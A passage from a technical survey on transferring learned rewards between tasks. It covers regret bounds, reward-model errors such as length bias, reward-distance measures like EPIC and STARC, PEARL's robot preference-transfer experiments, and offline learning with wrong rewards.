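| One expert, small change (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | As above, with similar dynamics and rewards of limited size | Reuse after a minor update to a tool |
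| Chosen dynamics (Villin and colleagues) | A reward that is a weighted sum of known features; dynamics that the learner can select | Labels collected in a simulator with adjustable users or tools |

The assumptions about states and features are the hardest to apply to language reward models. In a finite environment the expert can visit every state, but a language reward model has to score text that no rater has seen. The theorems also assume that the true reward is the same in both tasks, so they do not cover an objective mismatch such as the old carpet penalty.

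## Mathematical results: how a mismatch of objectives becomes systematic error

The delivery robot took a needless detour in the second building only because it kept its old carpet penalty. When the source and target tasks differ in this way, we can bound the damage with a short calculation if we know how far apart the two rewards are.

### The basic bound

Suppose the source reward and the target reward differ by at most ε for every state and action. Let J_S(π) and J_T(π) be the discounted totals that a policy π collects under each. The totals differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, γ²ε on the third and so on, which adds up to

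$$|J_S(\pi) - J_T(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let π_S be the best policy for the source reward and π_T the best for the target reward. The regret of using π_S on the target task is

$$J_T(\pi_T) - J_T(\pi_S) = \big[J_T(\pi_T) - J_S(\pi_T)\big] + \big[J_S(\pi_T) - J_S(\pi_S)\big] + \big[J_S(\pi_S) - J_T(\pi_S)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy beats π_S under the source reward. The other two are each at most ε/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound of this form for an agent that faces several rewards in one environment.

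With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 2. That is small if rewards range from 0 to 1, since a policy could collect up to 100. If rewards range from 0 to 0.02, the bound is useless because no policy can collect more than 2.

No general bound can be smaller. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 2ε in the target task, but the source reward gives ε to both. An agent trained on the source reward has no reason to prefer either, so it may always take the worthless action and lose 2ε on every step. Usually the loss is much smaller. For the delivery robot, ε is 4 and γ is 0.9, which gives a bound of 80, but the actual regret is 1.54. The bound assumes an error on every step, while the robot's source and target rewards differ on only one square. Reward shaping can also make ε very large without changing the best policy.

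The derivation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the bound also holds in a new environment if the agent retrains there. Reusing the old policy is riskier. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) derives a bound for that case with a second term,

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,(R_S + R_T)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sets of dynamics give to any outcome, and R_S and R_T are the largest rewards. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and both rewards reach 1, this term is 396, about four times the most that any policy could collect.

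Even a small limit on regret rules out negative transfer only if the policy the developer already has loses at least as much.

### Small average error, large loss

The requirement that the rewards agree everywhere is hard to meet, because reward-model training reduces only the average error over the behaviour that people happened to compare. Training a policy on the learned reward can then steer it towards behaviour where the rewards disagree.

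Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. All but one are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining response is worth 0, but the model gives it a 2. The average error is only 0.002, and only one in 500 random pairs includes the bad response, so a test on labelled pairs would rarely catch the mistake. But a policy that picks the highest-scoring response picks the bad one every time.

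More labels do not always lead to a better policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a favourable case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. But a feature counts towards this error only to the extent that it varied between the compared responses, so a wrong weight on a feature that never differed within a pair adds nothing to it. Zhu and colleagues show that in some tasks the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

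A single response with too few comparisons is enough to produce such a loss. Suppose raters have compared response A thousands of times but response C only once, against A, and A's true reward is higher by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that one label has a 27% chance of favouring C. If it does, C's fitted score ends up as far above A's as the training method allows, and the policy chooses C. The expected loss is 0.27, and further labels on other responses don't reduce it.

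Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that are rare in the data. With pessimism and enough coverage, the policy's loss also shrinks as √(d/n). *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a related guarantee for data that cover a good policy well. Pessimism may not always be necessary, since *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for using the fitted reward directly. Those guarantees depend on how well the data cover a reference policy. All of these results assume that the labels reflect the true reward, so they do not apply when the source labels contain systematic errors.

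### What a penalty for drifting can do

Developers of language models rarely let a policy simply maximise a reward. They usually subtract β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives the 1,000 responses equal probability, the trained policy chooses the bad response 0.27% of the time when β is 1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.1. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a learned score grows without limit and one response receives all the probability. The paper treats this case as unrealistic and assumes bounded scores instead. The example above shows that a bound alone isn't enough, because the result depends on the size of the error relative to β.

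The penalty also makes it easier to recover from a poor source reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, consider a developer who has several source reward models of unknown quality and is collecting target labels. A policy trained on one of these models may be good enough to use but never try the best responses, so the developer would not learn from the new labels what the policy is missing. Without the penalty, this can happen even with an almost optimal policy, because it might always give the second-best response.

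Huang and colleagues prove that with the penalty, a policy close to the best in value must also give reasonable probability to the responses that the best policy favours. They measure this by a coverage coefficient, which is 1 when the two policies are identical and grows as the first policy gives those responses less probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 1 and a policy 0.1 short of the best, their formula limits the coefficient to about 1.9. With a β of 0.1, the limit is nearly 500 million, which is too high to be a practical guarantee. Their algorithm transfers from the policy with the highest estimated value on the target, choosing among the source policies and one trained on the new target data. The developer can therefore abandon bad sources, but needs target labels to identify them.

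### How a score comes to reward length

Errors from limited data are partly due to chance, but a spurious feature causes errors that persist even with unlimited source labels. A simple calculation shows when these persistent errors become serious.

Each response has a quality q and a length ℓ, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In both tasks, raters always prefer the higher-quality response. The reward model's only inputs are the length and a noisy signal of quality, x, which equals q plus independent Gaussian noise of variance v. Quality and length have a correlation of 0.6 in the source task, perhaps because writers who knew more wrote more, and −0.6 in the target task, perhaps because writers pad weak answers.

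The best linear score on the source is the combination w_x x + w_ℓ ℓ that predicts q with the smallest squared error. With ρ for the source correlation, its weights satisfy

$$(1+v)\,w_x + \rho\,w_\ell = 1, \qquad \rho\,w_x + w_\ell = \rho,$$

which gives

$$w_x = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2}.$$

Without noise, the weight on length is zero. As the noise grows, length becomes a more useful clue and its weight rises. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on Gaussian data like these would give the same ratio of weights, and therefore the same ranking.

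The correlation c between score and quality determines pairwise accuracy. If ρ′ is the correlation between quality and length in the task where the developer uses the score,

$$c = \frac{w_x + \rho' w_\ell}{\sqrt{(1+v)w_x^2 + w_\ell^2 + 2\rho' w_x w_\ell}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}.$$

For v = 1, the weights are 0.390 and 0.366. On the target, the numerator is 0.390 − 0.6 × 0.366 = 0.171 and the denominator is 0.517, so c is 0.33 and the accuracy is 60.7%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

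| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Weight on length | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Source-trained score, on the source | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Source-trained score, on the target | 60.7% | 42.4% |
| Score that ignores length, on either task | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Target-trained score, on the target | 78.5% | 74.1% |

The transfer gap is about 18 points with the clearer signal and 32 with the noisier one. Target accuracy falls below chance only with the noisier signal. The clearer case is still negative transfer if the untuned model already ranked responses by the signal alone, because source training then lowered its target accuracy by 14 points. A developer who tested only on the source would see no warning, since using length raises accuracy there by 3.5 points with the clearer signal and 7.4 with the noisier one.

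The source-trained score does worse than chance only if the quality signal is weak and the correlation between quality and length flips. If quality and length become unrelated in the target task, the score is still 70% accurate with the clearer signal and 59% accurate with the noisier one. If the correlation flips from ρ to −ρ, accuracy drops below 50% only when the noise variance exceeds (1 − ρ²)/ρ², which is 1.78 here. A clear enough quality signal therefore keeps the model above chance even if it never learns that length is irrelevant.

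Selecting responses with a reversed score gives worse results than picking at random. If a developer samples 16 target responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept response has an average quality of c times 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 standard Gaussian draws. In the noisier case, this is −0.42, compared with zero for a response picked at random. The score that ignores length would give 0.88.

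Real reward models aren't linear and the features of text aren't Gaussian, so these percentages do not predict what happens to a language model.

### When the hidden cause changes

A similar failure can occur even if every clue keeps its meaning. In *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025) study one-step decisions in which the agent sees only a proxy for the condition that matters. In one of their examples, a car must use camera images to choose a driving style for the weather.

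Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road looks pale 80% of the time when it is icy and 20% of the time when it is dry. In the source data, roads are icy 10% of the time, so a pale road has a 31% chance of being icy and driving fast is usually right. In a target task where roads are icy 60% of the time, the same image means an 86% chance of ice. The rule learned from the source data, to drive fast on pale roads, is then usually wrong, even though the camera, the roads and the goal are the same.

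Deng and colleagues ran two simulations, one with binary variables and one with Gaussian variables, to compare agents that reused such a rule with agents that learned from the target alone. Regret kept growing at a constant rate for the agents that reused the rule but grew ever more slowly for the others, which is negative transfer relative to a baseline with no source data.

In their repair, the agent keeps the source estimates of how each action performs in each kind of weather, because these transfer, but recalculates the probability of each kind of weather given the image, because this doesn't. In the binary case, it can infer the new frequency of ice from unlabelled images. Pale roads make up 56% of the target images, so the estimated frequency is (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 60%, which is correct. The repair requires source data that record the true weather, and a proxy that relates to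 the weather in the same way in both tasks.

The length example violates that last condition because the relationship between quality and length changes between the two tasks, while the distribution of quality stays the same. Preference datasets also rarely record the true quality of a response separately from its labels, so the method would be hard to apply to them directly.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

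The largest difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they make an agent behave, because shaping or rescaling a reward can change this difference without changing behavior. Training a policy on the learned reward and watching it is more direct, but the policy may be harmless only by chance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

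Gleave and colleagues therefore compare rewards without training a policy, using a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They first convert each reward to

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Any shaping cancels. Raising the potential of s by 1, for example, lowers r(s, a, s′) by 1 and raises the term −r(s, A, S′) by the same amount. EPIC then correlates the converted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution:

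$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{corr}}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

A small EPIC distance limits regret, even under dynamics that the developer hasn't seen. The bound is 16K‖r‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward, γ is the discount factor, and K measures how much more often either of the two optimal policies could make a transition than the coverage distribution samples it. With uniform sampling, 20 states and five actions, K can be as high as 2,000. At that K, if γ is 0.9 and ‖r‖ is 1, the distance would have to be below about 0.000003 to guarantee regret of less than 1.

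EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards, as long as coverage is broad. Gleave and colleagues tested it on the moved-wall maze from Fu and colleagues. They also built a reward called Mirage, which is correct almost everywhere but is higher at a rarely visited spot than at the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance × 1,000, random-policy coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
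|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distinguished Mirage from the true reward only on the mixture of random and expert behaviour, not on the expert's path. The length example has a similar problem. With the noisier signal, the Pearson distance between the source-trained score and true quality is 0.40 on source responses and 0.79 on target responses, so a measurement on source data would understate the mismatch on the target.

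EPIC achieves broad coverage by drawing states independently, but this produces transitions that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for these transitions. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the dynamics into account, but does not derive a regret bound.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the dynamics more thoroughly. Its Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) distances ignore shaping, scale, and differences between next-state rewards that average out under the dynamics. For example, in the source task, the three rewards for the button to room A or room B, which fitted the same demonstrations, are identical under STARC. Under the target's dynamics, the one that favours waiting becomes the opposite of the other two. A developer should therefore calculate the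 distance using the target's dynamics.

The STARC guarantee bears directly on negative transfer. Let r₁ be the true target reward and r₂ the borrowed one. If r₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(r_1, r_2),$$

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. π₁ need not be optimal. It can be the policy that the developer already has, in which case the left side is the harm done by moving to one that the borrowed reward prefers. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for the worst pair of policies, so a large distance means that some change approved by the borrowed reward would do real damage. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can provide such a lower bound for every environment at once, since in some environments actions make no difference.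 STARC avoids the problem by measuring distance in one environment at a time.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy. The distance should be 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. Such estimates can rank rewards correctly, but they can't show that two rewards are close.

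Each of these distances also needs a reference reward to compare the borrowed reward with, and a developer who knew the true target reward would have no reason to borrow one. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in once from a large set of human data and measuring other rewards against it. The distance to the true reward is then at most the distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's own error. For a transferred reward, this means collecting target labels after all. They also suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, on the grounds that a larger cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weak evidence if all the models learned from the same source, because they could all have learned to reward length.

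## Robot experiments: preference labels moved to a new task without new labels

PEARL, a method from Liu and colleagues, matches robot trajectories across two tasks and copies the preference labels from the source task to the target task, so it needs no labels from the target task. On one set of simulated tasks, arms trained on the copied labels succeeded 84% of the time, against 92% for arms trained on labels computed for the target task. The gap is modest, but it is much less clear how much of the success came from the source task's preferences.

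### Matching trajectories by their distances

Comparing a button-pressing trajectory directly with a drawer-opening one means little, because the same entry in the state may describe a button in one task and a drawer handle in the other. Sometimes the two states also have different numbers of entries. PEARL therefore measures distances only between trajectories of the same task, and uses the pattern of those distances to link the two tasks.

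Call the source trajectories x₁ to x_M and the target trajectories y₁ to y_N, with d_s and d_t for the distances within each task. PEARL looks for the matrix T that minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}.$$

The entry T_ij is the weight linking x_i to y_j, and all trajectories of a task get the same total weight. The sum is small when trajectories that are close together in one task link to trajectories that are close together in the other. This procedure is called Gromov-Wasserstein matching. The label for a pair of target trajectories is then a weighted sum of the source labels,

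$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'}),$$

where z is 0 if the first trajectory of the pair is better and 1 if the second is. Because these sums are small, PEARL stretches them to run from 0 to 1. It then turns every value above 0.5 into a 1 and the rest into 0.

A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. In the button task, trajectory A presses the button, B stops just short of it, and C waves in the air. A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 4 apart. In the drawer task, trajectories D and E are also 1 apart, E and F are 3 apart, and D and F are 4 apart. Linking A to D, B to E and C to F reproduces every distance, so the sum is zero, the lowest possible. Each link has a weight of 1/3. The value for the pair (D, F) is 1/3 × 1/3 × 0 = 0, and for (F, D) it is 1/9, which becomes 1 after stretching. Both labels mean that D is preferred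 to F. In the same way, D is preferred to E, and E to F.

Now suppose that F is the only trajectory that opens the drawer, while D and E stall near each other and E gets slightly further. The correct match links A to F, B to E and C to D. Its sum is 16/9, or about 1.8, so PEARL rejects it and gets all three labels backwards. The distances measure how the trajectories are spread out, but they don't indicate which end of the spread is better. The method works only if successful and failed trajectories are spread out similarly in both tasks.

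Rounding also hides uncertainty. Suppose each task has two trajectories, and the correct links have weights of 0.26 and the wrong ones 0.24. Squaring these weights gives 0.0676 and 0.0576. If these are the only values to stretch, they become 1 and 0, so a nearly even choice between labels is treated as certain.

### A reward model that allows for bad labels

To limit the damage from bad matches, Liu and colleagues use a reward model that gives each step a mean and a variance in place of a single score. Training minimises

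$$L = L_{\text{mean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{sampled}} + \alpha\max(0,\ \eta - h).$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, computed from the means. The second is the same loss computed from rewards sampled from the model's distributions. In the last term, h is the entropy of a distribution, which grows with its variance, and η is a target level. Without this term, training would shrink the variance to zero, because random variation only increases the sampled loss.

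The sampled loss makes a surprising label count for less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label pulls on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. If the model scores one trajectory 4 points higher than the other, a label against it pulls with a strength of 0.98 and a label for it with 0.02, a ratio of about 55 to 1. If sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the gap, the average strengths in the sampled loss are about 0.81 and 0.19. With λ at 0.1, the value for most of the experiments, the ratio for the two loss terms combined drops to about 29 to 1. An isolated wrong label therefore does less damage, but this doesn't help if most of the labels are wrong in the same way.

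The trained reward model scores every step in a stored set of target trajectories. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, then uses these scores to train a policy from the recorded data, without trying out actions.

### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Eight of the pairs come from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and two from Robomimic, where human operators of varying skill controlled the arm. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 100 to 1,000 scripted labels computed from the target task's true reward. Another baseline transferred the labels using plain similarity between source and target trajectories. The success rates are means over five runs.

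| Source → target | Accuracy of matched labels | Success, scripted target labels | Success, plain similarity | Success, matched labels | Success, matched labels and robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press → Window Open | 87.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Button Press → Door Close | 78.0% | 94.8% | 63.6% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Button Press → Drawer Open | 76.6% | 96.6% | 18.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
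| Button Press → Sweep Into | 69.5% | 86.0% | 48.8% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Faucet Close → Window Open | 87.0% | 89.2% | 21.2% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Faucet Close → Door Close | 72.0% | 94.8% | 38.8% | 72.8% | 86.4% |
| Faucet Close → Drawer Open | 77.0% | 96.6% | 56.4% | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Faucet Close → Sweep Into | 68.4% | 86.0% | 14.0% | 71.6% | 75.2% |
| Square → Can (Robomimic) | 70.0% | 35.6% | – | 32.8% | 34.8% |
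| Square → Lift (Robomimic) | 63.2% | 68.8% | – | 62.0% | 74.4% |
| Meta-World average | 76.9% | 91.7% | 38.1% | 76.5% | 84.0% |

On the Meta-World pairs, the average transfer gap is 15 points with the ordinary reward model and 8 with the robust one.

From Button Press to Door Close, matching did slightly worse than plain similarity. The standard deviation over the five runs was 49 points, so the arm must have closed the door nearly every time in some runs and hardly ever in others. The robust model raised the average, but its standard deviation was still 29 points. Door Close was also the worst target for a third method, which learns a policy from labels without a reward model. That method's success rate there fell from 76% with scripted labels to 47% and 42% with matched labels.

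More accurate labels did not reliably produce better policies, so something besides the labels was affecting the outcome. For Door Close, the labels from Button Press were more accurate than those from Faucet Close, but the robust model did worse with the Button Press labels. The least accurate labels, for lifting a cube, gave a higher success rate than scripted labels, though both rates varied by around 20 points between runs. With cosine distance, which compares angles, label accuracy on the same cube task rose from 63% to 66% while success fell from 74% to 69%.

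### Does task similarity predict label accuracy?

Liu and colleagues report that labels transfer more accurately between similar tasks. They measured the distance between tasks in two ways. The first is an older measure called reconstruction error. For the second, they trained a network on each task to compress its data into short vectors, then compared the vectors. Label accuracy had a correlation of −0.43 with the first measure over eight task pairs and −0.67 with the second over ten.

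If the pairs were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to +0.4 for the first correlation and from −0.9 to −0.1 for the second. But the eight Meta-World pairs combine only two sources, Button Press and Faucet Close, with four targets. Switching the source changed label accuracy by at most 6 points for any target, while switching the target changed it by up to 19. The source also barely affected the second distance measure. The correlation may therefore mean only that some targets are easier to label from any source. A better test would keep the target fixed and vary the source widely.

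They also state that PEARL's performance diminishes across large domain gaps, and name simulated walking and running tasks as an example.

### What the source labels could contribute

Each source set contained only four trajectories. In Meta-World, two came from a policy that solves the task and two from a random policy. Labels on such a set can capture little more than a preference for competent movement over random movement, which also holds in all the target tasks. Raising the number of source trajectories from 4 to 16 left average label accuracy at 81.8% on the two pairs tested, which suggests that the first four already contained all the information the method could use.

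These experiments therefore barely test a mismatch between the objectives of the source and target tasks. For example, raters might prefer an arm that presses a button gently over one that presses it hard, when the target task is to open a stiff drawer that needs a firm pull. Both source trajectories would be competent, but copying the label to the drawer task could teach the arm to pull too gently.

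How PEARL samples the target trajectories also makes the matching easier. It sorts them into two clusters and draws two from each, so if one cluster contains the successes, the matching only has to identify which one. A wrong choice reverses all four labels that compare trajectories from different clusters, out of six labels in the draw. Later draws come from the same clusters, so the error may keep recurring.

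Liu and colleagues tested the robust model by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of scripted labels at random. It did significantly better than the ordinary model at the higher noise levels. This is good evidence about random mistakes, but it is little evidence about systematic errors like those from a mismatched cluster.

"Zero-shot" also needs qualifying, because the Meta-World target trajectories came from agents the researchers had trained with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted target labels. PEARL never used those labels, but it benefited from the skill the agents had acquired through them. A developer with a new task would have no such trajectories. The researchers also changed λ or α for two of the ten pairs, and such settings are hard to choose without checking success on the target.

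The experiment closest to a test for negative transfer used 0 to 20 scripted labels from the target task and added matched labels to bring the total to 100. It compared the robust model trained on this mixture with an ordinary model trained on the scripted labels alone. The robust model did much better, especially when there were few scripted labels. The source labels probably helped, but the choice of model may account for some of the difference. None of the experiments trained a policy on the same target recordings without preference labels, so they can't show how much the recordings alone contributed.

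### Offline learning can succeed with the wrong reward

Policies trained on recordings can work well even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true reward in stored data with zero, random numbers, or its negative, and then trained policies as usual. On many datasets the policies still worked, and some outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

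Their explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about situations missing from the data, so a policy learns to stay where it has data for as long as possible, whatever the reward. The data can also be biased in a helpful way. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Each recording stopped if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so staying within the data led the agent to the key. It solved the task with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that imitated the recordings failed.

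Li and colleagues express the first part as a constrained problem. With r̃ for the wrong reward, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves approximately as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the data}.$$

If every policy that meets the constraint is nearly optimal for the true reward, the choice of training reward r̃ hardly matters. Offline learning can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data are biased so that this condition holds.

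They also tested 15 Meta-World tasks, including two of PEARL's targets. For each task they recorded 110 trajectories, 10 from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with added noise. The table gives success rates for conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the five algorithms they tried.

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 83% | 82% | 92% | 83% |
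| Drawer Open | 78% | 66% | 65% | 84% |
| Button Press | 88% | 83% | 84% | 94% |
| Window Close | 100% | 100% | 59% | 55% |
| Door Open | 82% | 7% | 12% | 0% |

On Window Open, a reward that penalised progress was as good as the true one. On Door Open, all three wrong rewards were ruinous. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the helpful bias of a dataset by

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negated}})},$$

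where J* is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. If we use success rates and take 100% as the best, this gives 5.6 for Window Open and 1, the lowest possible value, for Door Open. The figures are somewhat flattering to the wrong rewards, because the researchers picked the training settings for each reward by true performance.

PEARL trains its policies with IQL, one of the five algorithms. IQL got gradually worse as the reward moved away from the true one, but in many Meta-World tasks it stayed close to a policy that imitates the data. Some of PEARL's success might therefore have come without any useful labels.

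There are two reasons to doubt this. First, Li and colleagues had modified Meta-World so that an episode ends when the arm reaches its goal, which the algorithm treats as staying there forever. In the ordinary version every episode lasts 500 steps, and they say that its data do not in general have the helpful bias. Second, PEARL's own baseline, which used labels from plain similarity, had an average success rate of only 38%, and 21% for Window Open with Faucet Close as the source. Bad labels clearly did damage there, so the recordings alone did not guarantee success. It is unknown whether a zero reward would have scored 30%, which would mean the matched labels were responsible for most of the success, or 80%, which would mean plain similarity caused severe negative transfer and matching added little.

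Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check on offline results. For transferred labels, the check takes little extra work because it reuses the same recordings and needs no new judgements. It also matters beyond offline learning, because a transferred reward that seemed harmless offline may mislead a policy that learns by trying actions. Such a policy is not constrained to the behaviour in the old recordings.

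### A few labels from the target

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, allow the learner some target labels and use source tasks to reduce how many it needs. They train a reward model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. If ψ stands for the model's parameters and D_i for the labels from task i, each training step is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big).$$

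The inner expression is the model after one small update on task i. The outer step searches for parameters that work well after this update, even if they suit no single task beforehand. On a new task, the learner collects labels in batches. After each batch, it restarts from the pretrained parameters and adapts them to all the target labels collected so far.

The source data covered 10 Meta-World tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 scripted labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels. On six new tasks, the method generally matched earlier results while using a twentieth of the target labels. PEBBLE, which uses no source data, learned nothing useful from that few. Because both methods had the same number of target labels, this comparison is close to the one that defines negative transfer, and it shows a clear benefit from the source data. A version that started from the pretrained parameters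 but never returned to them did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so how a learner uses source knowledge also matters.

One experiment also involved conflicting objectives. A simulated running robot had to learn to run at 1.5 metres per second after the reward model had trained on ten other speeds. A trajectory at 2.5 metres per second is excellent for one of those source tasks and bad for another, so no fixed reward could satisfy them all. Speed matters in every task, but a method without target labels could not have learned which speed the new task required. About 100 target labels were enough to establish this, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

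The method also helped on a physical arm, although the target task there differed from the source tasks only in the goal position. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the goal, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres with PEBBLE. Both distances were more than the 2.5 centimetres that Hejna and Sadigh counted as success.

Door Close was again a problem when a person supplied the labels. PEBBLE failed completely to close a window but made some progress with the door. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it, whereas their pretrained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. They cite this as a case of pretraining constraining the reward model too much. It is the clearest example in these experiments of a habit from the source tasks persisting in a target task that doesn't need it. However, the evidence comes from one user and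 two runs per method, and their explanation is a guess from watching the behaviour. They also expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the source tasks, but they did not test this.

### General reward models for robots

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried to build one reward model for many robots and tasks. Most use vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, to rate how well a recorded attempt carries out a written instruction. The source data is then a huge mixture, and the target may be a new task, a new robot body or both.

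*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 such models across a wide range of real robot tasks and bodies. It criticises an earlier benchmark for using only six tasks and only successful demonstrations. The lack of failures is especially relevant here, because a reward model that gives every attempt a high score would do well on that benchmark. *Robometer* (2026) evaluates rewards on unseen tasks and bodies, and separately tests whether a robot can learn from those rewards. In one of its examples, only its own model identified a successful attempt as a success.

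A robot's learned reward can fail on new objects even when the kind of task stays the same. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) argue in *GIFT* that rewards learned from demonstrations fail in new environments because they depend on spurious features of the training data. Their method uses a language model to infer the user's intent by contrasting preferred with rejected behaviour, then uses that intent to decide how the reward should apply to new objects. In four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects, it ranked pairs better than methods that relied on similarity of appearance or meaning. PEARL's plain-similarity baseline had a related weakness, since trajectories can look alike without being equally good.

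Two other papers reach different conclusions about the same method. *TOPReward* (2026) takes its reward from the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to words, without any training on robots. Unlike PEARL, it includes a baseline policy that imitates demonstrations without using a reward. Across six tasks on a real robot arm, giving more weight to high-scoring demonstrations improved on plain imitation, at best from 7 successes in 10 to 10 in 10. That difference could easily be chance in a single task, but the improvement was consistent across the tasks.

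*D&A* (2026) found that *TOPReward* gave high rewards to both successful and failed attempts, and that a robot trained with it succeeded only 5% of the time. The two results may be compatible, because a reward that can't recognise failure does little damage when the data consist mainly of competent demonstrations, much as in the offline experiments with wrong rewards. A robot that learns from its own attempts produces many failures, so the same weakness is serious. The 5% figure comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and it shows harm only if the robot would have done better without the reward.

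In the same paper, the rival method first described what happened and then judged it, and on one task it raised a real robot's success rate to 100% in about 90 minutes. It also improved with more capable underlying vision-language models, whereas *TOPReward* and *RoboReward* got worse. So a developer who upgrades the model can't assume that the borrowed reward will improve too.

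## Cross-dataset experiments: language reward models trained on one set of preferences and tested on another

Researchers can check whether a simulated arm opened a drawer, but they can't look up the true reward for a helpful answer. They therefore judge how well a language reward model transfers by how often it agrees with the labels in a second preference dataset.

### Six datasets in two categories

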